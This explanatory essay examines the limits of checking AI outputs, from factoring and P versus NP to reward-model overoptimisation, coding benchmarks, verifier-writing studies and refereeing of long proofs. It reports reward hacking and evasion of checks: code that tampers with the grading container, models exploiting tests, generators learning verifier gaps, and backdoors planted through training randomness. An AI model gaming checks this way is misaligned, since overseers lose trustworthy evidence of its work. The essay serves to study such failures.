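# When Checking an Answer Is Not Easy: The Limits of Output Verification

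## Dividing the work between searching and checking

Output verification means deciding whether to accept an answer by examining the answer itself, regardless of who or what produced it. Teachers do this when they mark arithmetic, and journals attempt it when they send papers to referees. It matters for AI because AI systems now produce proofs, programs and research papers faster than people can read them, and methods for establishing that such a system deserves trust remain imperfect. A common proposal is to split the work between an untrusted AI system that searches for answers and a trusted checker that accepts only the right ones. In *Automation and Validation*, the applied mathematician John D. Cook writes that an AI that is right 90% of the time could be very valuable, provided its users can identify the 10% of answers that are wrong.

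### A worked case

Pomerance (1996), in *A Tale of Two Sieves*, recalls a high-school mathematics contest, around 1960, that gave entrants five minutes to factor 8051, that is, to write it as a product of smaller whole numbers. Trial division, which means trying 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes until one goes in exactly, is sure to work. If 8051 can be factored, it has a prime factor no larger than its square root, which is about 90. There are 24 primes below 90, and the first that works is 83, the twenty-third. Pomerance was sure he could get through them in time, but he spent a couple of minutes looking for a clever way, started dividing too late and missed the problem. The clever way is to notice that 8051 is 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which is (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97.

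Checking that answer takes a few seconds. 83 × 100 is 8300, and subtracting 83 × 3, which is 249, leaves 8051. The check works just as well whether the contestant saw the trick, worked through the divisions, guessed, or copied from a neighbour.

The saving is small with a four-digit number, and it disappears for anyone who spots the trick, but it becomes enormous with longer numbers. A 1977 magazine column estimated that one 129-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years to factor. The quadratic sieve, which Pomerance invented, factored it in 1994, and a computer can multiply the two factors back together in a tiny fraction of a second. Pomerance points out that predictions of how long such methods take rely on an unproved assumption that certain numbers in the calculation behave as if they were random. The factorisations don't depend on that assumption, because anyone can check a proposed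 factor by dividing the number by it.

The *generator* is the person or system that searches for and proposes an answer, here the contestant or the sieve. The *verifier* is the person, program or procedure that accepts or rejects it, here the multiplication. A verifier is *sound* if it never accepts a wrong answer. A *certificate* is extra information that lets a verifier confirm an answer with far less work than finding it took. The factor 83, for example, is a certificate that 8051 is not prime. The *specification* states exactly what an answer must satisfy.

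Even this specification needs careful wording. "Two whole numbers whose product is 8051" allows 1 × 8051, which is correct but useless. Requiring both numbers to be greater than 1 excludes it. If the question asks for prime factors, the verifier must also check that each factor is prime, because multiplying 83 by 97 doesn't show whether either is.

If the specification is right and the verifier is sound, the generator doesn't need to be trusted, because a bad one can only waste time. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) explain in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* that an error in the untrusted generator can make a check fail but cannot make a false statement pass.

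### Questions with short certificates

In theoretical computer science, NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. "Short" and "quickly" mean that the certificate's length and the checking time grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's size, such as its square or cube. One example is "Does 8051 have a factor between 2 and 90?", for which 83 is a certificate. Another is satisfiability, which asks whether any setting of a row of on-off switches obeys every rule in a given list. Ten switches have 1,024 possible settings, and 300 have more than there are atoms in the observable universe, but checking a proposed setting only requires going through the list of rules.

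P is the class of questions that a computer can answer quickly with no certificate to help it. Everything in P is also in NP, and the P versus NP problem asks whether the two classes are the same. Most computer scientists believe they differ, in which case some questions have answers that are quick to check and slow to find. Nobody has proved it, and the problem is still open. (A proof would not settle the matter for factoring, which might turn out to be easy even if P and NP differ.)

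The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a bolder guess about the gap between searching and checking, held that the worst-case time for solving satisfiability problems grows exponentially with the number of switches. An OpenAI system refuted it in October 2026 (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*). Searching therefore takes less time, relative to checking, than most theorists had assumed, but it may still take far too long to be practical. A running time of 2 to the power √n is below the exponential threshold, yet for n = 10,000 switches it comes to about 10³⁰ steps. The refutation also does not establish that P equals NP (Popular AI, 2026, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*).

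### The optimistic case

Jan Leike, then working on AI alignment at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that the pattern also holds outside mathematics, and that "evaluation is easier than generation" across many domains. People can tell who is winning a football game even if they can't play, and can compare smartphones they couldn't build. Companies can judge their employees' work in a fraction of the time it took to do, since otherwise promotions and firings would be close to random.

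Leike's most careful example is academic research, where he grants that evaluation is notoriously difficult. A paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and 12 hours to review, with four reviewers spending three hours each. Yet reviewing committees agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two committees that each accepted one paper in four at random would agree 62.5% of the time, and committees that agree can both be wrong. Leike limits his conclusion to the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

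The better argument, to my mind the one that carries most of the weight in later work, concerns help with checking.

In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) considered an AI system that writes an entire code base. People are bad at finding bugs in that much code. If a second system points to a faulty line and gives an input that triggers the bug, confirming the bug is far easier than finding it. The line and input together act as a certificate that the code is faulty.

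Leike also lists exceptions. Buyers of nutritional supplements cannot test them without laboratory equipment, and the market often fills with poor products. Signing your name is easier than judging whether a signature is genuine. It is very hard to tell whether a block of data is an encrypted picture of a dog, though making one is easy. He still extends the principle to AI safety research, a step that remains in dispute.

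### Questions that lose their certificate

A small change to a question can leave it without a short certificate. An input that crashes a program is a short certificate for the claim that the program crashes, but the claim that it never crashes covers every possible input, so no single input can establish it. Testing every input is also impossible, since a 64-megabyte file can take more than 2 to the power 500 million different forms.

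A mathematical proof can cover all those cases at once, and AI has made such proofs much easier to write. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. These certificates are long. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or some 33 lines per instruction. A proof-checking program can get through a proof of that length, which a human reviewer could not do in any reasonable time.

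The statement was also narrowed so that it could be proved. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantees apply to 239 specified entry points, to inputs under 64 megabytes, and to a model of the computer and its operating system. They are much stronger than what testing can offer, but they don't prove that the program never crashes.

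The claim "this plan is safe" is even harder to check, because it covers everything that might happen once the plan is under way, and nobody has an exact statement of what "safe" requires. In *What TLA+ can and can't check*, Wayne (2026) writes about TLA+, a language for describing and checking system designs, and points out that you can't verify a property until you have one to verify. TLA+ can express the rule that at most one traffic light is ever green, but a junction that obeys this rule can still be dangerous if a tree hides the lights.

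### Whether checking is easier in general

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has argued that using P versus NP to show that checking is easier than finding is close to circular. NP contains, by definition, only questions whose answers are easy to check. So the conjecture that P ≠ NP supports a much weaker claim, that checking is easier than finding when checking is easy.

He offers a counterexample. A program halts if it eventually stops. It is easy to write a program that halts, such as one that prints "hello" and stops. But no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program halts, as Alan Turing proved in 1936. Suppose a program H could always do this correctly. One could then write a program D that runs H on D's own text and does the opposite, looping forever if H outputs "halts" and stopping if H outputs "runs forever". H's output for D would be wrong in both cases, so H cannot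 exist.

The example compares two different jobs. The generator needs only one halting program of its own choosing, while the verifier has to handle any program. Given the same job, the verifier need never do worse than the generator, because a verifier with a reliable method for solving the problem can check an answer by solving the problem again. This helps little if someone turned to an untrusted generator because they had no such method.

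People who delegate work also need to check only the program they receive, not every possible program, and they can reject it. Suppose someone asks for a program that halts and receives one that searches through every proof from the standard axioms of arithmetic, stopping only if it finds a contradiction. Whether that program halts depends on whether the axioms are consistent, which is a deep question about the foundations of mathematics, so it is sensible to send the program back and ask for a simpler one. A cooperative generator can keep to answers that are easy to check.

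Wentworth replies that the generator may not be cooperative. Under pressure to pass the check, it may produce one of the rare programs that seem certain to halt but don't. On this view, writing secure software is easier than establishing that someone else's software is secure, because the defender has to look everywhere for a flaw that an attacker can hide in one place. The other side answers that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone has found it, since an attacker can prove that a security hole exists by using it. The two sides therefore disagree about how often a flaw is hard to confirm even after someone has pointed it out.

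Wentworth's criticism of the general principle stands. Everyday examples don't establish the principle, because people tend to outsource jobs whose results they can judge. But a narrower form of the reply holds. A verifier can reject everything it cannot follow and still be sound, though it will also reject correct answers that are obscure. This works wherever clear answers exist and the generator can find them, which is true for factoring and a great many ordinary programs but has not been shown for claims like "this plan is safe".

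### Claim, artefact and verdict

Eigner and colleagues separate three things that people tend to conflate when they call something "verified". The *claim* is what someone asserts in words. The *artefact* is what the verifier actually checks, such as a formal theorem, a statistical script or a simulation. The *verdict* is the result of the check, such as "proof accepted" or "p < 0.05". In the contest problem, the claim is that 8051 has factors other than itself and 1, the artefact is the multiplication 83 × 97, and the verdict is that the product equals 8051.

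There is a gap between the claim and the artefact being checked, and another between the artefact and the verdict. Good tools close the second gap, because a calculation that a reliable tool accepts is correct. No tool closes the first. If a script analyses a different subset of the data from the one the paper describes, its verdict is still correct for that subset but does not verify the paper's claim. Similarly, a formal theorem can differ from the sentence it is meant to capture.

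There are many examples in software. Eigner and colleagues cite work on a standard coding benchmark in which a substantial share of supposedly correct solutions failed more thorough tests. The original tests, which those programs had passed, were only a substitute for the actual requirement. Cook found a starker example while working for Amazon's drone programme. Collision-avoidance software had been formally verified, but the guarantee held only for two objects flying at precisely constant velocity and precisely the same altitude, and Cook remarks that aircraft flying that way would not need the software.

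Running more tools does not help with the first gap if they all misread the claim in the same way. Their outputs will match, so Eigner and colleagues do not count agreement between AI systems as evidence that the artefact matches the claim.

### Four conditions

The division of labour works only if four conditions hold at once. First, the specification has to describe what is wanted, which the drone software's specification did not do.

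The verifier has to be sound, and many quick checks are not. Cook describes consistency checks, such as confirming that a transaction's inputs equal its outputs, as necessary but insufficient. A check on a proposed factorization of 8051 could compare only the last digits, but it would accept both the correct answer, 83 × 97, and 83 × 87, which is 7221.

Using a generator to search for answers saves reviewers work only if checking an answer is easier than producing one. Leike raises the case of code that might contain a trojan, a hidden malicious function. Reviewers cannot safely run such code to test it, so they have to read it, and he concedes that rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the hidden flaw.

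Errors must also not be selected to pass the check. A contestant who makes an arithmetic mistake will often get the last digit wrong, so the last-digit check catches a good share of honest mistakes. But a contestant who knows the rule and cares only about passing can submit 3 × 7. Leike gives a more serious example: a malicious system can plant a hidden behaviour in an AI model by controlling only the randomness used in training, and a reviewer who has never heard of the technique will miss it. A commenter on Leike's earlier essay *A minimal viable product for alignment* argued that optimising for safety strategies that look promising to a human reviewer also rewards strategies that fool the reviewer. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because anyone who produces many candidates and keeps whichever one passes is selecting for passing, and a wrong answer that fits a weakness in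 the check passes as easily as a right one.

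## What a strong search does to an imperfect check

A verifier that seldom errs can still accept more wrong answers than right ones. Suppose a generator proposes 1,000 answers, of which 100 are right, and the verifier accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. It accepts 95 right answers and 45 wrong ones, so about 68% of what it accepts is right. If the question is harder and only one proposal in 1,000 is right, the same verifier accepts 95 right answers and 4,995 wrong ones out of 100,000 proposals, so only about 2% of what it accepts is right.

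Write p for the share of candidates that are right, s for the rate at which the verifier accepts right answers (one minus the false rejection rate), and f for the false acceptance rate. Right answers that pass make up a fraction ps of all candidates, and wrong answers that pass make up (1 − p)f. The share of accepted answers that are right is therefore

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

The same rule explains why most positive results in screening for a very rare disease are false alarms. Passing the check multiplies the odds that an answer is right by s/f, which is 19 in this example. Odds of 1 to 9 become 19 to 9, and odds of 1 to 999 become 19 to 999. For 95% of accepted answers to the harder question to be right, s/f would have to be about 19,000, which means a false acceptance rate of roughly one in 20,000. A second check of the same quality multiplies the odds by another 19, but only if its mistakes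 are independent of the first one's.

A sound verifier has an f of zero, so every answer it accepts is right, however small p is. This is why blind search is harmless in factoring.

### Searching until something passes

On the easier question, each candidate has a 14% chance of passing, so 30 tries yield at least one pass 99% of the time. On the harder question, the chance is 5%, and 100 tries are enough. More tries make a pass practically certain, but they don't make the passing answer more likely to be right, because the candidates rejected before it have no bearing on its quality. The chance that it is right stays at 68% on the easier question and 2% on the harder one.

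That assumes every question is equally hard. When difficulty varies, an answer that passes only after many rejections is less likely to be right. Suppose half the questions are easy, with p = 0.5, and half are hard, with p = 0.001, and nobody knows which are which. An answer that passes on the first try is right about 86% of the time, but one that passes after nine rejections is right only about 5% of the time, because the question is almost certainly hard.

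Programmers face this problem with unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. A test suite is a partial check because it covers only the inputs its author thought of. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an early study of repeated sampling, drew 10,000 answers to each of a set of mathematics problems and found that correct answers were rare for many of them. Repeated sampling then needs a way to pick out the rare correct answer. For software, the same study reports that unit tests can accept incorrect programs and reject correct ones.

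Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured what this does to accuracy. They had models write solutions to short Python exercises, kept those that passed the original tests, and ran them through a much larger hidden suite. Weaker models produced more solutions that passed the original tests but failed the hidden ones. Retries cannot raise accuracy above the share of passing solutions that are right, so some weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, a strong model at the time, even with unlimited computing.

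Stroebl and colleagues then assigned a penalty to each wrong answer that passed the check. The best number of tries was often below ten even when computing was free, and for weak models with large penalties it could be zero. The easier question above shows why. It yields 95 right answers for every 45 wrong ones, so using them is worthwhile only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about 2.1 times the benefit of a right one.

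Those exercises have long been too easy for current models, but the ceiling follows from arithmetic, so it applies to them too. A better generator raises p on any given question, but people then give it harder questions, and it may also be better at finding what the check misses.

### When the generator learns what the verifier misses

The false acceptance rate is the share of a particular generator's wrong answers that the verifier accepts, so it depends on the generator as much as on the verifier. For the last-digit check on 8051, the rate is low for careless contestants and 100% for one who exploits the rule.

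Suppose training against the verifier teaches the generator to exploit the verifier's gaps, so that half of the generator's wrong answers pass. With p = 0.1 and s = 0.95 as before, 95 right answers and 450 wrong ones now pass out of 1,000 candidates, and the share of passing answers that are right falls from 68% to about 17%. The verifier's code has not changed, and anyone who measured its false acceptance rate before the training would still quote 5%. If f rises above s, a pass becomes evidence that the answer is wrong.

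*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites an extreme case, an exploit that scored 100% on three leading coding benchmarks without solving a single task. The official checks ran inside a software container that the submitted code could alter, and they accepted whatever output came back. Models also find such exploits without help. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that the nonprofit evaluator METR detected more test exploitation by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same set-up.

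A check that gives a score has the same weakness as one that passes or fails. Where a task has no tests, developers often use a *reward model*, a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new answers. They train the generator to score highly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured the result in an artificial setting. A fixed "gold" reward model stood in for people, and a second reward model, the proxy, learned from its preferences. As the researchers optimised against the proxy, the gold score rose and then fell. With reinforcement learning, the gain in the gold score followed the curve

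R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where α and β are fitted constants and d measures how far training has moved the generator from its starting point (the square root of a quantity called the KL divergence). The first factor dominates early on, and the logarithm wins later. On this curve the gain peaks at about 37% of the distance at which it vanishes altogether. Penalising the generator for moving away from its starting point did not measurably improve the gold score it reached at a given distance.

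The 2022 work left open how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of K or log M, whichever is smaller. K is the KL divergence, which measures optimisation effort, and M is the number of comparisons in the data. The log M limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and carry no information about any others. If the quality of answers follows a bell curve, the best of n answers beats the average by only about √(2 log n) standard deviations. Even perfect use of the data therefore cannot yield more than this formula gives for n = 2M, and optimising much beyond K ≈ log M gains nothing and risks doing harm.

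Because the ceiling depends on the logarithm of the number of comparisons, extra data raises it slowly. Going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by about 11%, and doubling it requires raising the original number of comparisons to the fourth power. Aouad and colleagues tested the rule using a 70-billion-parameter model in place of human judges, with proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and the rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Search puts the same pressure on human judges and on the significance tests of experimental science, but in those cases nobody has a gold score to plot.

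### Code that passes its tests

Code is the best-measured case, because experts can review submissions that pass the tests. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff then read 15 of its submissions and judged that none could be merged as written. Four of the 15 had passed every test, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had documentation problems, and one got the core function wrong. METR estimated that such passing submissions needed an average of 26 more minutes of human work, on tasks that had taken people 1.3 hours.

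A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), had actual maintainers review the fixes. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects, with hidden tests to grade each fix. Four maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes without knowing who had written them. As a baseline, they also reviewed human fixes that the projects had already merged, and accepted 68% of them. After METR scaled the results by that baseline, the maintainers' acceptance rate was still 24 percentage points below the automatic pass rate, and about half of the fixes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

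Some of the rejected fixes broke other code or failed to solve the problem, but many were rejected over style or project conventions, so the study does not show that half of the passing fixes were wrong. The agents had one attempt, without the feedback that human contributors normally get, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR thinks better prompting could remove many of the faults. The study still shows that a fix can pass the tests without being ready to merge, so people who read a benchmark score as the share of fixes ready to merge will overestimate the agent.

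Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, built a benchmark around the second claim. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), maintainers of 36 projects wrote the tasks and the grading criteria, spending more than 40 hours on each task. One task requires a single function to handle all warning messages. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly sent the first line of a long warning through the new function and the remaining lines straight to the error output. The program behaves the same either way, so an ordinary test would not catch this. But if someone later changed where the function sends its messages, only the first line would move, and the maintainer counts this as a reason to reject the model's code.

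The procedure for hardening these criteria is meant to reduce both kinds of error. Each task's author acts as a lazy or dishonest programmer and tries to pass with a deliberately wrong solution, then writes a valid solution unlike the reference to see whether the criteria wrongly reject it. By Cognition's own count, the benchmark's false acceptance rate is 81% lower than that of SWE-Bench Pro, an intended successor to SWE-bench Verified. When the benchmark came out in June 2026, Opus 4.8 had the highest score on the 50 hardest tasks, 13.4%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 6.3%. Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on the full set of 150 tasks.

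### Tests that reject correct work

Tests also reject correct answers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that a correct solution need not have. One suite imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that was not in the description, such as fixes for two other bugs that the original programmer had dealt with at the same time.

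About 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark, are flawed. Epoch AI, a research group, had earlier estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%. Even 16% may be too low, because an audit of problems that a model fails will find tests that are too strict but mostly miss tests that are too lax. Zhang and colleagues cite a separate count of 26 problems whose tests accepted wrong fixes.

False rejections do harm even though the generator can try again. In the formula, halving s does as much damage as doubling f, and over-strict tests also change which answers get through. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. A competent programmer working from the description would have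 failed those tests.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken too. Human reviewers said the main problem in 9.4% of tasks was tests that let incomplete fixes pass, and an AI-assisted review found such tests in 4.1%. The benchmark's top score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

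### Why writing a verifier is harder than applying one

Someone who writes a check, unlike someone who applies it, has to decide in advance how to treat every answer that anyone might submit. Zhang and colleagues give three reasons why coding agents find this hard. First, the verifier will have only the evidence that an attempt leaves behind, which differs from what the agent sees while writing the verifier. Second, some requirements are missing from the task text. For example, company policy may require a customer-service agent to confirm a refund before making it. Third, programmers normally debug by running tests, but the agent can't test the verifier on the attempts it will judge because they don't exist yet.

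*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI models write programs that check solutions. Each of 19 models received the instructions and environment for 222 tasks and wrote a program to pass or fail any attempted solution. The tasks covered calls to software tools, changes to the state of a simulated system, and code fixes. The researchers then ran the programs on 4,993 hidden cases: 1,566 valid solutions, many of them unlike the reference, and 3,427 invalid ones, including 798 deliberate attacks on the check. Reliable labels were themselves hard to get, and the team discarded 45 of its original 267 tasks because the benchmarks' own verifiers were faulty, 35 of them because skipped tests counted as passes.

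Every model generated verifiers that were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. Depending on the model, they rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of valid ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best overall, rejecting 94.6% of invalid solutions and accepting 67.4% of valid ones. If those averages held for a question where 10% of solutions are valid (p = 0.1), about 58% of the accepted solutions would be right.

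One of its verifiers shows how such errors go unnoticed. The task was to handle a customer's request to close a credit card. The agent's list of permitted operations left out a harmless look-up of the customer's past disputes. All nine valid solutions used that look-up, so the verifier rejected them. The agent's own trial solution did not use the look-up, and it failed for an unrelated reason. The agent then submitted the verifier without having seen a correct solution pass.

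In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, 88% to 96% of false rejections came from verifiers that rejected every case they were given, right or wrong. Such a verifier looks secure against attack, but s is zero for that task, so any answer that a strong search gets past it is certain to be wrong. The benchmark's attacks were also written beforehand and did not adapt to each verifier, so its attack figures probably overstate how secure a verifier will be when a generator trains against it.

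*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared how well the same models judge solutions and write tests for them. Each model judged 2,464 solutions to 164 programming exercises, one at a time, and wrote its own test suite for each exercise from the description alone. Of these solutions, 1,560 had passed a demanding reference suite. The main models, from the open Qwen2.5 family, judged well, scoring 0.74 to 0.90 on F1, a measure that combines the share of correct solutions accepted with the share of accepted solutions that are correct. Their test suites rejected at least 94% of the wrong solutions but accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct ones, for F1 scores of 0.31 to 0.59.

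The fault lay mainly in the expected answers. In a closer look at one model, 70% of the test suites ran properly but failed because the model had picked a sensible input and miscalculated what the program should return. Chen and colleagues repaired the suites by running a known-correct solution on the chosen inputs and substituting its outputs for the model's. The share of that model's suites that accepted a correct reference solution rose from 21% to 69%, and the repaired suites still caught about 95% of wrong solutions. Discarding every suite that rejected a known-correct solution also cut false rejections, from 58–92% to 5% or less, but left few suites.

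Both remedies require a correct solution, which is often what the search was meant to find. The models were also fairly old and wrote their tests in a single pass, without extended reasoning. With reasoning, the gap between judging and writing test suites shrank from 0.27 to 0.10 for a Claude Opus model but did not shrink for GPT-5.1. VerifierBench shows that much newer agents, which can run code as they work, still have the same bias towards rejecting good answers.

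### Evaluation without true labels

All of these measurements relied on something better than the check under study, such as a larger test suite, a gold model or a panel of engineers. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) examines what can be learned without any such source of truth. It studies calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. A model that is 90% confident in each of 1,000 answers is well calibrated if about 900 of them are right. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1.

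Wang's theorem covers any estimate of this error made without true labels, using only the questions, the model's answers and confidences, and other signals derived from the model. The worst-case expected error of such an estimate is at least min(L, 1)/2, where L limits how sharply the gap can vary with confidence. When L is 1 or more, this bound is one half, however many questions the evaluator uses.

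The proof uses two hypothetical worlds, one in which 900 of the 1,000 answers are right and one in which only 400 are. The model's answers, confidences and internal workings are the same in both, so any estimate based only on these is also the same. But the true calibration errors are 0 and 0.5, so the estimate must be off by at least 0.25 in one of the worlds. Making the true errors differ as much as possible gives the bound of one half. Wang also applies the result to AI judges of any ability, as long as they work only from questions and answers.

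That last step is too strong for many ordinary questions. It requires both worlds to be possible, and sometimes the question itself rules one out. A judge that can multiply can work out the label for "Is 83 × 97 equal to 8051?" without being given it. The theorem applies where the judge cannot do this, or where its errors coincide with the model's. An evaluator who had seen only the model's own opinions could not tell whether a confident answer was knowledge or error.

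Wang's experiments support a weaker conclusion than the theorem. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, confidence did predict accuracy, with correlations from 0.55 to 0.95, so a model's self-assessment can help sort its answers. Confidence predicted the size of the calibration gap poorly, and the correlation was not statistically significant in most pairings of model and benchmark (80% according to the paper's abstract, 89% according to its results section). But some of these tests used only a handful of data points, and on MMLU the correlations ran from 0.39 to 0.53, so confidence there carried more than "zero information" about the gap. The result is best read as a warning against certifying a system from its own outputs. It does not rule out judges that are useful but come without a guarantee.

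Some true labels are therefore needed, and the rarer the errors, the more labels it takes. If a model errs once in 1,000 answers, an evaluator needs at least on the order of 1,000 labelled answers to detect miscalibration of that size. Wang proves that it helps to choose which confidence levels to test. Ten times as many labels cut the uncertainty by a little over half when the evaluator picks questions at random, and by about two-thirds when the evaluator chooses them well.

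A verifier's false acceptance rate takes just as much work to measure. The harder question at the start of this section required a rate of about one in 20,000. To establish with 95% confidence that a verifier meets that rate, an evaluator would have to run about 60,000 answers known to be wrong through it, and it would have to reject every one. Those answers would also have to come from the generator in use, after its training, because a weaker generator's mistakes would make the verifier look better than it is.

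## Long proofs read by people

When a mathematician submits a proof to a journal, an editor asks one or two specialists to referee it. They usually work unpaid, take months and sometimes years, and rarely check every line. A good referee finds the key step, asks how it overcomes the obstacle that stopped earlier attempts, tries the argument on small cases, and makes sure that it doesn't also prove something known to be false. The referee then reads closely, mostly where the proof looks doubtful. Published proofs leave out many steps that specialists can fill in, so a single "it follows that" may take the referee an hour to check.

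Nobody knows the false acceptance rate of this process. Some simple arithmetic shows how it should change as proofs get longer.

### One error in 10,000 steps

Suppose a proof has 10,000 steps, and each step has a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error that breaks the proof. The chance that every step is right is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. So even an author who averages only one such error per 10,000 steps will get a proof of this length wrong more often than not.

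Now give the proof to a referee who catches 90% of errors, and let the author fix whatever the referee finds. The average number of errors drops from 1 to 0.1, and the chance that none remain rises to about 90%. If the errors are plausible ones, of the kind that look right to a trained eye, the referee may catch only 30% of them. An average of 0.7 errors then survive, and the chance of a correct proof is only about 50%. For a proof of n steps, with an error rate of ε per step and a referee who catches a share c of errors, the chance is roughly

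e^(−nε(1 − c)).

The formula also shows that when the weaker referee reports no errors, the chance that the proof is right rises only from 37% to 50%.

| Steps in the proof | No referee | Referee catches 90% | Referee catches 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 99% | 93% |
| 10,000 | 37% | 90% | 50% |
| 20,000 | 14% | 82% | 25% |
| 50,000 | 1% | 61% | 3% |

The editor's choice of referee hardly matters for short proofs but becomes very important as proofs get longer. An editor who wants to be 95% sure of a proof can rely on the better referee for up to about 5,100 steps, but on the weaker one for only about 730.

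The simple calculation assumes that errors occur independently at each step and are all equally easy to catch, but neither assumption is true. Errors cluster, because an author who misreads a definition will misuse it each time it comes up. If every misunderstanding produces ten wrong steps, and the average is still one wrong step per 10,000, then 90% of 10,000-step proofs contain no errors before anyone has read them. Clustering therefore makes error-free proofs more common than the simple calculation implies.

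It overstates how much adding referees helps. Suppose half of all errors are obvious and half are plausible, and each referee catches 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the plausible ones, or 50% overall. After ten such referees, the 10,000-step proof is about 84% certain to be correct, compared with 99.9% if every error were equally easy to catch, because the plausible errors get past most referees. The 84% would be lower still if the referees had all trained in the same tradition and tended to miss the same errors. Referees also tire, so the catch rate itself probably falls as a proof gets longer.

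### Kepler and abc

In two famous cases, a proof was too long for its readers to check fully. In 1998 Thomas Hales, helped by Samuel Ferguson, announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which holds that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more than about 74% of space, the density of a greengrocer's stack of oranges. The proof consisted of some 300 pages of text and about three gigabytes of computer programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most respected journals in the field, appointed twelve referees. After four years they reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. The editor told Hales that the referees would never be able to do so, because they had run out of energy.

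The 99% is hard to interpret. Under the assumptions above, a 10,000-step proof reaches that figure only if its referees catch 99% of errors, and nobody could measure whether these referees did. The *Annals* published the written part of the argument in 2005. Hales wasn't satisfied, and had already begun writing out a revised version of the whole proof so that a computer could check every step. That took him and more than 20 collaborators until 2014. During the project they published a list of errors in the original, none of which invalidated the theorem. The referees had been right about the conclusion, but it took another decade of work to establish that.

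Checking a claimed proof of the abc conjecture has gone worse. The conjecture compares the sum c of two whole numbers a and b, which have no common factor, with the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 1 + 8 = 9, those primes are 2 and 3, so the product is 6, which is smaller than 9. The conjecture is that c is seldom much larger than the product. More exactly, for any power greater than 1, c exceeds the product raised to that power in only finitely many cases.

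In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers, about 500 pages in all, in which he claimed to prove the abc conjecture with a theory he had invented. Few people managed to read them. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, two leading specialists in neighbouring areas, spent five days in Kyoto discussing the papers with Mochizuki. They concluded in *Why abc is still a conjecture* that the proof has a gap at Corollary 3.12 of the third paper, where the argument compares sizes across several copies of the same mathematical objects. They argued that if one keeps consistent track of how the copies match up, the resulting inequality is too weak to prove anything. Mochizuki replied that his theory has to keep apart things that they had treated as identical.

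A Kyoto journal published the papers in 2021. Mochizuki was its chief editor but had stepped aside from handling them. Kirti Joshi, a mathematician in Arizona, has since proposed another way to prove the disputed result, but both Mochizuki and Scholze reject his argument. The papers have passed peer review, but many of the people best placed to judge them think the proof fails.

This case bears on the dispute over whether flaws are easy to confirm once someone has found them. Scholze and Stix named the corollary and explained their objection to it, but years later experts still disagree about that step. Most mistakes in mathematics are easier to confirm. Everyone accepts that a sign is wrong, for example, as soon as someone points it out. But when the two sides cannot agree on what the definitions allow, pointing to the alleged flaw does not settle the argument.

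### 722 papers in a day

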